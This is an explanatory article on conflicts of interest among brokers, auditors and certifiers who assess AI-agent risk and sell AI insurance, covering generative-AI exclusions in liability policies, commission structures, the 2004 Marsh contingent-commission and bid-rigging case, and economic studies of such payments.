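# Conflicts of interest in advisers who assess AI risk and sell AI risk products

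## Who assesses AI risk and how they are paid

An AI agent is software, usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks such as placing orders or moving money. A company that uses one needs to know whether it is safe enough and whether the company's insurance will pay if it causes harm. Few companies can answer either question alone, so they turn to insurance brokers, consultants, auditors and firms that issue certificates. Many of these advisers also sell, or earn a share of, what the company buys after hearing their advice, so their income depends partly on what they find. Insurance brokers and bond raters faced this conflict of interest long before AI.

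A building contractor with forty employees might use an AI agent to prepare estimates, order materials and answer customers. If the agent specifies too light a beam, and two years later the beam fails and hurts someone, the contractor is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. A Canadian tribunal has already ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot misled, holding the airline responsible for the information on its own website (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

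### Why ordinary insurance no longer settles the question

Until recently, the contractor's ordinary insurance policies would not have mentioned AI. The main one is commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. A separate part covers wrongs such as defamation. These policies covered AI losses because nothing in them excluded such losses. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The name recalls "silent cyber". Some twenty years ago, insurers realized that their standard policies covered hacking losses they had never priced, so they excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. The law firm Fenwick sees AI following a similar path.

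The new exclusions came from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Most US general liability insurers build on ISO's standard wording. ISO published the forms in July 2025 with an edition date of January 2026. Each is an endorsement, a page that insurers can add to a policy to change its terms. According to Verisk's description in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. Form CG 35 08 applies to cover for products and completed work, which a contractor relies on after a job closes, so it could apply to the failed beam.

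The scope of the exclusions depends heavily on the phrase "arising out of", which also appears in CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025). According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from Big "I", the US association of independent insurance agents, the forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. That definition covers the model inside most AI agents. Rosanes (2026) points out in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that if a contractor used AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job, the exclusion could apply to a later claim on that job. No leading court case has yet settled how far these exclusions go. Some insurers have written broader ones. W.R. Berkley's bars claims over "any actual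 or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's bare allegation might be enough to trigger it.

The number of policies that carry such an exclusion is harder to establish. Trades Coverage, a licensed seller of insurance, went through state records and found 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were in force. But a filing only gives an insurer the right to use a wording, which it may never do. AIG filed for an exclusion and said it had no current plans to apply it, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The contractor therefore has to read the policy to find out whether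 it contains an exclusion.

Insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI as well as policies that exclude it. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has since 2018 sold a policy that pays when a model performs worse than an agreed measure. Testudo, a specialist in AI cover, launched its product in January 2026, and the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines that June. Eligibility differs between insurers. AXA XL's endorsement of October 2024 covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Testudo planned to insure companies that use other firms' AI and turn away the developers. Contractors have even fewer options, because Trades Coverage found no separate AI policy on the "admitted" market, meaning from insurers that a state licenses and whose policy wording it reviews.

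### Who the contractor can ask

A company would naturally turn first to its broker, who finds and arranges insurance and acts for the buyer. Large construction companies keep risk managers who watch for changes in policy wording, but at smaller contractors, Rosanes notes, that job falls to the broker. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) advises companies to push their broker for AI endorsements or separate AI policies. In a July leaflet, Chubb (2026) warned brokers that clients would want them to interpret changing wordings and explain the gaps. Chubb has itself filed AI exclusions, so some of those gaps may be in its own policies. Brokers have also begun to assess the AI itself, with tools such as Aon's AI Risk Diagnostic.

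A consultant advises the contractor on how to run the agent, including which tasks to give it, who checks its estimates, and what to log. An auditor examines the agent, or the contractor's controls over it, and reports how they compare with a set of criteria. A certifier goes further and issues a certificate that the system or the organization meets a written standard. The contractor can show that certificate to customers and insurers who will never see the agent at work.

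An insurer takes the premium and pays the claims, and it may assess the risk first. Underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, and Munich Re has done its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool whose performance it insures. A managing general agent designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers, which carry most or all of the losses. One such agent, Armilla, sells AI cover of up to $25 million per customer, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London.

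One firm often holds several of these roles. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) set out to combine insurance, audit and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025), and its certificate, AIUC-1, comes from the same company that arranges the insurance. Gallagher Re, a broker that works for insurers, offers to review the silent AI exposure in their existing policies and also helps them develop new AI products.

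### How the advisers earn their money

The simplest payment is a client fee, where the contractor pays the adviser a fixed sum or an hourly rate. The adviser earns the same whatever insurance the contractor buys, but an hourly rate gives the adviser a reason to prolong the inquiry.

More often, the insurer pays the broker a standard commission, which is a percentage of the premium on each policy. In an invented example, a contractor pays $20,000 a year for general liability insurance and the commission is 15 percent, so the broker earns $3,000. If the broker recommends a separate AI policy at $10,000 a year and the contractor buys it, the broker earns another $1,500 at the same rate. If the broker instead reads the existing policy, finds no AI exclusion and advises the contractor to buy nothing, the broker earns nothing extra.

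Insurers also pay brokers contingent commissions on top of the ordinary commission. These are usually paid once a year, on all the business a broker has placed with the insurer, and there are three main versions. Under a volume version, the broker might receive an extra 1 percent on everything once the total passes $5 million. If the contractor's $20,000 premium takes the broker over that threshold, it brings the broker more than $50,000 in extra commission, compared with the ordinary $3,000. A growth version rewards an increase over the previous year in the same way. A profit version depends on the underwriting result, which is premiums minus claims and expenses. It gives the broker a reason to bring the insurer careful clients, but also a reason to push less hard for one of those clients who has a large claim.

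Certifiers and auditors usually charge the organization they assess. That organization chooses the certifier, pays a fee for the certificate and pays again at renewal. Advisers may also earn referral fees for sending clients to other firms, as when a software vendor pays a consultant for each customer introduced. An assessor may charge little or nothing for the assessment in the hope of selling repair work, monitoring software or insurance afterwards.

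### Conflict of interest, bias and fraud

A widely used definition from medicine comes from the Institute of Medicine, then an arm of the US National Academies. By its definition, professionals have a conflict of interest when their situation makes it possible for a secondary interest to sway, more than it should, how they judge a primary one. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* explains that the primary interest is the well-being of those who rely on the judgment, and that having an interest is not the same as having a conflict. For the contractor's broker, the primary interest is that the contractor gets suitable cover at a fair price, and the secondary interest is the commission.

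A seller's conflict of interest matters more when the client relies on its assessment as independent advice. Testudo wants to sell AI insurance policies, and no buyer would take it for a neutral judge of whether they need one. But Testudo also gives brokers "AI exposure reports" to use with clients. When a client's own broker hands over such a report, the client may take it as advice given on their behalf, even though it is a seller's account of the risk. No evidence suggests that these reports exaggerate anything.

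The definition describes a situation, so an adviser can have a conflict of interest even when their judgment is sound. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* states that no particular behavior has to occur. If insurer A pays the broker more than insurer B does, the broker has a conflict in recommending A even if A is the better choice. Proving bias would require showing that the payment changed the advice, for example by comparing what many brokers recommended with and without it. Fraud also requires deliberate deception. A broker who invents a rival quote to make A look cheap commits fraud, and New York's attorney general brought a charge of this kind against the broker Marsh in 2004. Having a conflict does not in itself make an adviser in this field dishonest.

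The Institute of Medicine's test for conflicts of interest, as described in *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, weighs how likely the secondary interest is to affect the professional's judgment and how serious the harm would be. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the scope of the relationship and how much discretion the professional has. AI risk assessors have a lot of discretion. For example, the hallucination rate they report, which is the share of answers in which a model makes things up, depends on who runs the test, which questions they use, which version of the model they test and what business it serves, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Past losses do little to limit this discretion because they vary so widely. The cases of false AI output listed by CSIS range from one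 that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars to claims of $110 million against Google. An adviser can put the contractor's risk almost anywhere in that range without saying anything demonstrably wrong.

### Overstating and understating

Some paid advisers frighten clients into buying, which is what people who worry about paid advice tend to picture. The payments that reward this can also reward reassuring clients, sometimes for the same adviser.

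| Adviser | What overstating the risk can bring | What understating the risk can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | More cover sold, more commission | A cheaper quote, which wins or keeps the client |
| Consultant | Follow-on work | Another engagement from the manager whose project got a good report |
| Auditor or certifier | Repair work and repeat tests, if it sells them | Certificate fees and renewals |
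| Managing general agent | Demand for its policies | More applicants accepted, while insurers carry most of the losses |
| Insurer | Higher premiums | Faster growth, at the price of later claims |

The incentive to overstate is easiest to see in the market for AI cover. AIUC's report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which it wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI among others, argues that insurers' exposure to AI agents is largely unpriced in existing policies. Rosanes gives the report's figure as more than 90 percent. Some in the industry replied that AIUC profits from the growth of specialist AI cover, and the people who wrote the report acknowledged the criticism. That interest does not make the claim false, and Lyons, who has no AI policy to sell in the article, describes the same silent cover. The percentage deserves more caution than the general point. A forecast from Testudo's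 co-founder, George Lewin-Smith, also leaned toward overstatement. Before the ISO forms took effect, he predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use them immediately, but by the following July Verisk itself could not give a number.

Advisers do not always emphasize AI risk, even when they might gain from doing so. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, told investors in October 2026 that AI claims had been "very limited" so far, and he argued against broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Such exclusions create demand for separate AI policies, so a broker intent only on selling those policies would have reason to welcome them. But Marsh also has a commercial reason to oppose them, because its clients dislike gaps in their cover and it has to keep those clients.

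Understated risk is harder to notice than overstated risk. A contractor who fails one certifier's test can try another, so a certifier known for failing people may lose customers. Certifiers can respond to this pressure by giving the benefit of the doubt in close cases, which are common in AI assessment, even if no single test is corrupt.

### Four questions to ask of any adviser

The first question is who pays the adviser, because it is often not the party that hired them. For example, a contractor engages a broker, but the insurer pays the commission. The second question is how much the adviser earns in total, because an adviser can charge a modest fee for an assessment and earn much more from the work or sales that follow.

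The contractor relies on the broker's reading of the policy. More parties rely on a certificate, including customers, insurers and perhaps one day a court, and most of them had no say in choosing the certifier. Insurers have particular reason to rely on other people's assessments because they have little direct information. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025, it concluded that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little data on it.

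The third question is what the payment encourages the adviser to recommend, and the table gives only a first guess. A commission on premium encourages more cover. A volume bonus may not affect the amount of cover but may encourage the adviser to favor one insurer over another. This is steering, which means recommending a product because it pays the adviser more. When an adviser has several sources of income, the incentives can conflict, and it takes some arithmetic to tell which is larger.

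Finally, who bears the cost of an error depends on whether the risk was overstated or understated. If the broker overstates it, the contractor pays a needless premium every year and may never find out. If a certifier understates it, nothing happens until the beam fails. An insurer that made its own assessment would then pay for its own mistake, which gives it a reason to be accurate. A managing general agent has that reason only in part, and a certifier may not have it at all. Insurance Thought Leadership nonetheless objects that when the evaluator is also the insurer, the data is no longer independent. If the contractor's policy excludes generative AI, no insurer pays, and the company that built the model is unlikely to cover the loss. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid it over the previous twelve months, and its promise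 to cover customers' intellectual property claims does not extend to bodily injury. Most of the loss would stay with the contractor, or with the injured person if the contractor cannot pay.

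## Marsh and the payments it took from insurers

Marsh, whose chief executive now argues against broad AI exclusions, was the world's largest insurance broker in 2004. That October, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company over two practices. Marsh took contingent commissions from insurers, which was lawful, though few of its clients knew how large they were. Some of its staff also committed fraud by rigging bids, collecting false quotes so that clients would believe insurers had competed for their business. The commissions are the closer parallel for advisers on AI risk, because they can distort advice without anyone lying.

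### Placement service agreements

Until the late 1990s, each Marsh branch in the United States signed its own contingent commission agreements with insurers, according to New York Attorney General Eliot Spitzer's *Complaint filed in the Supreme Court of the State of New York*. Marsh then gave the job to a new Manhattan office, Marsh Global Broking, which also oversaw placement in the company's main lines of business. The office replaced many local agreements with large national ones, which it called placement service agreements and later market services agreements. Marsh's website said that insurers were paying for services such as distribution and product development. Spitzer answered that clients had already hired Marsh to take their business to insurers.

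The agreements could reward renewals as well as volume, growth and profit. In 2003 AIG agreed to pay Marsh a bonus of 1 percent of all renewal premiums if at least 85 percent of Marsh's clients with AIG renewed. The bonus rose to 2 percent at a renewal rate of 90 percent and to 3 percent at 95 percent.

### What a threshold does to advice

As with the contractor's policy earlier, one small premium can trigger a bonus on all the premium a broker has placed with an insurer. In this invented example, a broker has placed $49 million of premium with insurer A this year. A pays a contingent commission of 2 percent on the whole amount, but only if the total reaches $50 million. The broker has one policy left to place before the year ends. A quotes the client $1.00 million, and insurer B quotes $0.95 million for equivalent cover. Both pay a standard commission of 10 percent, and B pays no contingent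 commission.

| | Client chooses A | Client chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Client's premium | $1,000,000 | $950,000 |
| Standard commission | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Contingent commission from A | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Broker's total | $1,100,000 | $95,000 |

Choosing A costs the client an extra $50,000 and earns the broker an extra $1,005,000. In total, the broker earns more from the policy than the client pays for it. Of the broker's extra earnings, $5,000 is standard commission, which is slightly higher because A is more expensive. The other $1,000,000 is 2 percent of $50 million, and nearly all of it relates to policies that the broker placed earlier for other clients.

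With the same two quotes, the broker would have much less incentive to choose A at other times of the year. If it had placed only $30 million with A so far, this policy would not bring the total to the threshold, and choosing A would earn the broker only $5,000 more than choosing B. If it had already placed $60 million with A, it would get the bonus either way, and choosing A would earn it $25,000 more, which is the $5,000 plus 2 percent of the additional $1 million.

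Renewal steps like AIG's work the same way. Suppose a broker's clients have $100 million of premium coming up for renewal with one insurer, and the insurer measures the renewal rate by premium. If $94 million renews, the broker earns 2 percent of it, or $1.88 million. If $95 million renews, the broker earns 3 percent, or $2.85 million. Persuading one more client with a $1 million policy to renew earns the broker another $970,000, whether or not that client could do better elsewhere.

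The client sees two quotes, a 10 percent commission on each and a recommendation. To spot the problem, the client would need to know the broker's total with A, the terms of A's agreement and how much other business the broker expected before the year ended, all of which concerns other people's policies. Recommending A might not look odd either, since large policies rarely match in every term and A may have a better record of paying claims. If the client asked what the broker earned on the policy, even a truthful answer could mislead. Spread evenly over all the policies the broker placed with A, the bonus comes to 2 percent of each premium, or $20,000 for this client, which is a fiftieth of what the bonus was worth to the broker when it made the recommendation.

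### How Marsh ranked insurers

Emails that the New York Attorney General attached to the complaint describe how Global Broking directed business to insurers to earn contingent commissions. In February 2002 a managing director in its healthcare group sent nine colleagues a list of the insurers that paid these commissions. He told them that some agreements were better than others and promised "clear direction on who [we] are steering business to". A "tiering report" later sorted insurers by how favorable their agreements were to Marsh, and managers were told to place as much premium as possible with the top two tiers. In September 2003 another executive wrote that Marsh should place the next year's business with insurers that "have superior financials, broad coverage and pay us the most".

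Marsh also rewarded staff for moving clients. One employee's review praised the renewal of a large Miami health plan with an insurer that paid contingent commissions, which raised Marsh's revenue on the account from $120,000 to an estimated $360,000. The head of a Global Broking group reprimanded a Seattle employee for placing a policy directly with an insurer, pointing out that the central office shared some of its contingent income with local offices and that this placement had reduced Seattle's share. Marsh had meanwhile prepared its staff to tell clients that their advisers did not know the terms of specific agreements and so could not be influenced by them.

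Marsh told insurers the same thing. In November 2003 a Global Broking executive reported telling the president of ACE USA that ACE would have to pay "above market" for significant growth from Marsh.

A prosecutor chose these emails from the files of a brokerage with about 42,000 employees, and Marsh settled before any court had ruled on how typical they were. But the instructions came from managers who controlled placement, and they describe a policy rather than one employee's lapse.

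### False quotes

A broker can steer a client only so far, because a client who sees a cheaper quote can take it. A false quote removes that option. In *Testimony of New York State Attorney General Eliot Spitzer* (2004), Spitzer told a Senate subcommittee that brokers who had promised insurers a volume of business came under pressure to deliver it, which led them to rig bids.

The worst of the alleged bid-rigging was in excess casualty insurance, which pays for large liability losses after a company's main policy runs out. Marsh and AIG used three kinds of quote, according to the New York Attorney General:

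- An "A quote" applied when AIG already insured the client. Marsh named a target premium, and if AIG met it, AIG kept the business even if it could have charged less.
- A "B quote" applied when another insurer held the business. Marsh asked AIG for a quote that would lose, often at a price Marsh suggested.
- A "C quote" applied when no insurer held the business, and then real competition was possible.

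In an October 2003 email, an AIG underwriter wrote that Zurich, the existing insurer, had quoted around $750,000 and that the broker wanted a B quote of around $900,000 from AIG. Such quotes took little work because AIG's staff did the underwriting analysis only afterwards, when AIG won one of these accounts by accident.

In December 2002 ACE quoted $990,000 for an excess casualty policy for Fortune Brands, a maker of home and golf products, and raised the quote to $1.1 million the same day. An internal email the next day explained that ACE had beaten AIG on price and terms, and that Marsh had asked for the increase so that AIG would not lose the business. The client's loss can't be calculated without AIG's price, but the client was choosing from quotes that Marsh had altered.

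Small companies were affected too. In Florida, Marsh ran an office for businesses that paid between $25,000 and $200,000 a year in premiums. The lower figure is close to what the contractor pays. Underwriters from the insurer Hartford worked in the same office. Marsh employees often asked them to quote 25 percent above a given figure and assured them that Hartford would not win the business.

In one case Marsh invented a bid. A school district in Greenville, South Carolina, was spending $800 million on its buildings, and the program manager hired Marsh to find insurance for the work. Zurich and ACE were the serious bidders. Marsh already had a placement service agreement with ACE and wanted one with Zurich. In December 2002 a Marsh executive told Zurich that it was "neck and neck" with ACE, and asked in the same email where the agreement stood. A colleague asked a third insurer, CNA, for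 a proposal that would look competitive but lose. CNA had already said it was not interested, so Marsh submitted figures in CNA's name without its permission. Marsh recommended Zurich, which won the contract but never signed the agreement. Marsh had sought money from Zurich even though it stood to earn about $1.5 million for its work on the project.

A broker that received no contingent commissions could also benefit from false quotes. Marsh asked another insurer, Munich-American Risk Partners, for an inflated first quote so that Marsh could "negotiate" it down and impress the client. It also asked Munich to send people to client presentations when Munich was already out of the running, because Marsh needed to show some competition. Spitzer's account of how volume promises led to bid-rigging is plausible for the excess casualty accounts, but a broker that wants to look effective also has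 a motive to seek false quotes, so banning contingent commissions would remove only part of the temptation.

### The complaint and the settlement

Spitzer filed the civil complaint on October 14, 2004, accusing Marsh of fraud, restraint of trade and deceiving its shareholders. Two AIG employees pleaded guilty to criminal charges that day, and an ACE employee did so the next. Marsh suspended its market services agreements on October 15, according to Insurance Journal's *Marsh Halts All Controversial Brokerage Agreements* (2004). Shares in its parent company, Marsh & McLennan, lost nearly half their value within days. At least 30 states had opened investigations by mid-January 2005, according to *Contingent Commissions and Broker Compensation* (2005), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley Rein.

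Marsh settled with the New York Attorney General and the state's insurance superintendent on January 30, 2005. *Agreement Between the Attorney General of the State of New York* (2005) required Marsh to pay $850 million over four years into a fund for its clients. The money went to US clients whose policies had earned Marsh contingent commissions from 2001 through 2004, and none of it was a fine. Clients who took the money gave up their right to sue over the matter. The fund was about as large as Marsh's worldwide contingent income for 2003 alone, but it covered four years of US policies.

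The settlement dealt with the two practices in separate clauses. One barred Marsh from accepting contingent commissions, a ban that New York later lifted. Another barred it from knowingly requesting or accepting any quote that was not the insurer's honest estimate of the lowest premium it would take. Antitrust and fraud law already prohibited false quotes, but contingent commissions had been lawful.

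Marsh neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but it apologized, saying that "certain Marsh employees unlawfully deceived their customers" and calling their conduct shameful. It also closed Global Broking, according to Business Insurance's *MMC settles Spitzer charges for $850 million* (2005). Other large brokers soon settled over contingent commissions too. Aon settled with Spitzer for $190 million and Willis for $50 million, and Arthur J. Gallagher settled with Illinois officials for $27 million.

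### How large the payments were

Marsh had refused to tell investors what it earned from contingent commissions. Its chief executive said in July 2004 that the company did not report them separately because they were part of its business model. Four days after the complaint, the parent company said the commissions had totaled $845 million in 2003.

Sources give different percentages for that sum because they divide it by different totals. By Marsh & McLennan's own figures, reported in Hays (2004), *Marsh Comes Clean On Suspect Fees*, it was 12 percent of the $6.9 billion that the risk and insurance services division earned, but only 7 percent of the whole group's $11.6 billion, which also included investment management and consulting. *Brokers' Contingent Commissions* (McQuillian and Whitaker, 2010) evidently uses the division's share when it gives 12 percent of "total revenues". The last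 column below compares Marsh with other brokers by dividing each firm's contingent income by its revenue from insurance brokerage, consulting and related services, as listed in Webel (2004), *The 2004 Insurance Broker Investigations*, a report for Congress.

| Broker | Contingent commissions | Brokerage and consulting revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh & McLennan | $845 million | $9,376 million | 9% |
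| Aon | $200 million | $6,734 million | 3% |
| Willis | $80 million | $2,004 million | 4% |
| Arthur J. Gallagher | $45–50 million | $1,202 million | about 4% |

By this measure Marsh depended on these payments at least twice as heavily as its rivals. Size alone does not explain the gap, because Aon had more than two-thirds of Marsh's revenue but less than a quarter of its contingent income. An obvious possible explanation is the central office Marsh had built to negotiate the agreements and steer business to the insurers that signed them.

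It is less clear how much of the money was profit. Spitzer called it "almost pure profit" because, he said, Marsh did little or nothing in return. A month earlier, when Marsh disclosed the $845 million, it had said that it could not calculate a margin on the commissions. It put the cost of its global distribution work in 2003 at about $340 million, excluding any costs in local offices. If all of that cost is subtracted from the commissions, $505 million remains, which is more than a quarter of the division's $1.8 billion operating income.

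### What clients knew and what their refunds showed

Marsh had disclosed the existence of contingent commissions since at least 1998. In 1999 it agreed with the Risk and Insurance Management Society, which represents corporate insurance buyers, that any client could ask which of its insurers had contingent commission agreements with Marsh. The client could then estimate how much Marsh earned from them. CFO magazine reported that very few clients asked.

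Many buyers were already suspicious before Spitzer sued. The data firm Advisen surveyed risk managers at 330 organizations between May 13 and 20, 2004, and Insurance Journal reported the results. Of those surveyed, 69 percent considered contingent commissions a conflict of interest, and fewer than 20 percent found their brokers' disclosure entirely adequate. About 56 percent believed that their own broker did not always disclose the commissions. New York and California had announced investigations only weeks earlier, which may have raised these figures. The answers also reflected belief rather than knowledge, since buyers who could not see the payments could not check their suspicions. Asked about price, 56 percent expected that ending the commissions would leave insurance costs unchanged, and the rest split evenly between higher and lower costs. Economists later tested whether the commissions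 affected prices.

Under the settlement, Marsh had to send each eligible client a notice listing its policies, the premiums and the contingent revenue that Marsh attributed to each policy. Dave Hennes, who ran risk management at Toro, a maker of lawn equipment, told CFO magazine that Marsh had described the payments to him five years earlier as fairly insignificant. He had assumed they were less than 5 percent of his premiums. The notice showed that in some cases they were "nearly as much as full compensation", and Marsh offered Toro several hundred thousand dollars. Marsh offered Costco $661,000 and Illinois Tool Works $200,000. The Illinois Tool Works offer covered 253 separate items, an average of about $790 each, and the company's risk manager said the payments were much more extensive than he had imagined.

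These were experienced buyers at large companies, and Hennes had even had the arrangement explained to him. But he had heard only that contingent commissions existed and were small, and he needed to know the amount on his own policies. Even the notices may have understated Marsh's incentive. They gave each policy a share of the money, like the client's $20,000 share in the example of insurers A and B, which didn't show which policies had pushed Marsh over a threshold.

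### What became of the criminal cases

Prosecutors never charged Marsh itself, and they charged no one merely for taking contingent commissions. The charges in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *List of Criminal Actions* (2006) are for fraud, restraint of trade and larceny. Twenty-one people from Marsh and several insurers pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate. In September 2005 a grand jury indicted eight former Marsh executives. Officials accused them of arranging noncompetitive bids and defrauding clients of millions of dollars, according to Insurance Journal's *N.Y. AG Spitzer Indicts Former Marsh Execs for Roles in Bid Rigging* (2005).

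Two of the eight, William Gilman and Edward McNenney, went on trial in April 2007 before Judge James Yates, without a jury. In February 2008 he found each of them guilty of one antitrust felony, and the other charges ended in acquittal or dismissal. They were sentenced to 16 weekends in jail and five years' probation, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), but remained free while they appealed. After a second long trial, Yates acquitted three more in November 2009 and then dismissed the charges against the last three.

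In January 2010, at the prosecutors' request, Yates also dismissed the misdemeanor convictions of six people who had pleaded guilty and reduced three felony pleas to misdemeanors. The remaining charges were due to lapse after six months. One lawyer told Business Insurance (2010) that such a dismissal was the equivalent of a pardon "rather than a finding of innocence", since the defendants had admitted the crime under oath. Another thought it raised the question of whether the investigation had been justified at all.

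That July the judge threw out the convictions of Gilman and McNenney. Yates (2010), in *People v Gilman*, held that prosecutors had failed to give the defense evidence it was entitled to, including about 700,000 pages from the files of the insurer Liberty, which the attorney general's civil lawyers had obtained midway through the trial. Six witnesses on whom the verdict rested had also given sworn testimony elsewhere that undercut what they told the court. Prosecutors chose not to retry the two men, and by January 2011 no conviction stood against any of the eight (Insurance Journal, 2011).

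The antitrust charge required proof that the insurers had agreed among themselves to restrain competition, not just that each had separately done favors for Marsh. Yates noted that the case had been circumstantial from the start, with "no direct proof of insurance company collaboration". Its collapse therefore does not show that the quotes were genuine. However, the defense argued that Marsh's bidding process was standard in the industry and known to clients, and one broker later said that a quote for Intel, which another witness had called fake, was real. The emails from ACE and AIG, together with Marsh's apology, are still good evidence that Marsh staff asked for quotes meant to lose, but the evidence that the insurers conspired with one another is much weaker.

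## What studies found about contingent commissions

Marsh's emails show that some of its staff chose insurers based on what the insurers paid, but one company's emails can't show whether contingent commissions harm clients in general. After Spitzer's suit, economists and lawyers studied that question and whether a ban would also remove something useful. Most of their data came from insurers' accounts and the stock market, so they learned a good deal about how the payments affected insurers but much less about how they affected clients.

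### What a broker knows that an insurer doesn't

A broker who has worked with a contractor for years knows whether anyone checks the drawings and how often a job has nearly gone wrong, while the insurer has only an application form. If the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones, it charges them all an average price, which is too high for the careful firms. Some of those firms then leave, and the average cost of insuring the rest goes up. Economists call this adverse selection.

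A profit-based contingent commission gives the broker a reason to tell the insurer what it knows about a client. The law professor Epstein (2007), in *Contingent Commissions in Insurance*, compares accepting one to vouching for the client, because the broker agrees to earn less if the client turns out riskier than expected. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee's *Statement on the Insurance Brokerage Scandal* (2004), from a panel of academics and lawyers, adds that better information leads to more accurate prices. Careful clients then pay less, and every client has a reason to reduce its losses.

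In an invented example that ignores expenses, half of all contractors cost an insurer $10,000 each a year in claims, and the other half cost $30,000 each. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone $20,000. The broker earns a standard commission of 15 percent, plus 10 percent of the underwriting result on all its business with the insurer, so a loss on one client reduces the bonus from the others. If the broker tells the insurer which group a client belongs to, the insurer charges that group's true cost.

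| | Broker stays silent | Broker tells the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful contractor's premium** | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Standard commission | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Effect on profit share | +$1,000 | $0 |
| Broker's total | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| **Careless contractor's premium** | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Standard commission | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Effect on profit share | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Broker's total | $2,000 | $4,500 |

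The careless contractor may refuse to pay $30,000 and leave, and the broker would then earn nothing. This gives the broker a reason to keep quiet, but the profit share weakens that reason by cutting the reward for silence from $3,000 to $2,000, as supporters of the information argument describe.

The same payment gives the broker another reason to leave the careful contractor on an overpriced policy. The broker already earned more by doing so, and the profit share adds another $1,000. The finance researchers Hilliard and Ghosh (2007), in *Market Reactions to Attorney General Litigation Activity*, also noted that profit-based pay may encourage an agent to recommend a higher-priced policy for the same risk.

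Only competition protects the careful contractor. The broker could take the same information to a second insurer, which might offer $12,000, or a rival broker could do so and win the client. The best-known defense of contingent commissions depends on this competition. In *The Economics of Insurance Intermediaries*, Cummins and Doherty (2006) describe brokers as market makers who match clients with insurers. They argue that insurers bid harder for a client when they trust what the broker tells them, according to Insurance Journal's summary of an earlier version.

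Part of the reason is the "winner's curse". Suppose a client's true cost is $20,000 and three insurers estimate it at $15,000, $20,000 and $25,000. The lowest bidder wins the client and loses $5,000. Insurers know this, so they all bid higher. They can bid with a smaller margin when the broker's pay depends on the result, because the broker is then more believable. Cummins and Doherty think the payments also help new insurers enter a market, since a newcomer has no other way to be sure that brokers aren't sending it the clients nobody else wants.

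They also argue that steering doesn't benefit brokers, who earn most of their money from standard commissions that depend on clients' trust, so a poor placement made for a bonus would cost more than it brought in. This assumes that clients can recognize a poor placement, but the client choosing between insurers A and B in the earlier example had no way to do so. That broker also stood to gain about $1 million from recommending A. Losing the client would have cost it $95,000 a year in standard commission, so the bonus was worth more than ten years of the client's business.

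### Who paid for the favorable studies

The American Insurance Association, an insurers' trade group, funded and released Cummins and Doherty's original report. An industry critic called it "bogus", according to PropertyCasualty360's *AIA-funded study says bonus system might stimulate competitive bidding* (2005). Robert Hoyt, Randy Dumm and James Carson wrote another favorable study, funded by Big "I", whose members receive the commissions. They concluded that the payments were not "inherently bad for consumers" and kept smaller and midsized insurers in business, according to PropertyCasualty360's *study contingent revenues neither substantial nor insignificant* (2006).

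By the definition used for brokers, these researchers had a conflict of interest, but that doesn't make their findings wrong. Readers can inspect their reasoning in a way that clients can't inspect a broker's recommendation, and Cummins and Doherty's paper later appeared in the *Journal of Risk and Insurance*. The researchers also reported that insurers pass most of the cost of contingent commissions on to policyholders, a finding their sponsor had little reason to advertise.

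### Payments for volume

The information argument applies only to commissions that depend on claims. With these, the insurer learns over time whether the broker's clients were as good as the broker said, and pays accordingly. A volume bonus doesn't depend on how those clients turn out. Epstein, who defends profit-based payments, finds volume-based ones "somewhat puzzling" because nothing the insurer learns later affects the amount. If the insurer only wants to reward large brokers, it could raise their standard commission.

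The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee argues that a large volume of policies lets an insurer judge a broker and pay it by results. If a broker places 20 policies and each has a 5 percent chance of a claim, the insurer expects one claim. A broker whose clients are 30 percent more likely than average to make a claim would produce 1.3, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. With 2,000 policies, the insurer expects 100 claims, give or take about ten, so the worse broker's 130 would stand out. The committee adds that larger volumes lower the insurer's costs and strengthen the broker's bargaining position.

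These are good reasons for an insurer to want many policies from each broker, but they don't explain why the bonus should jump at a threshold, as it did in the example of insurers A and B. No information about one client could be worth as much as that broker's bonus. The insurer would get the same statistical benefit by paying a little more on each policy from the start.

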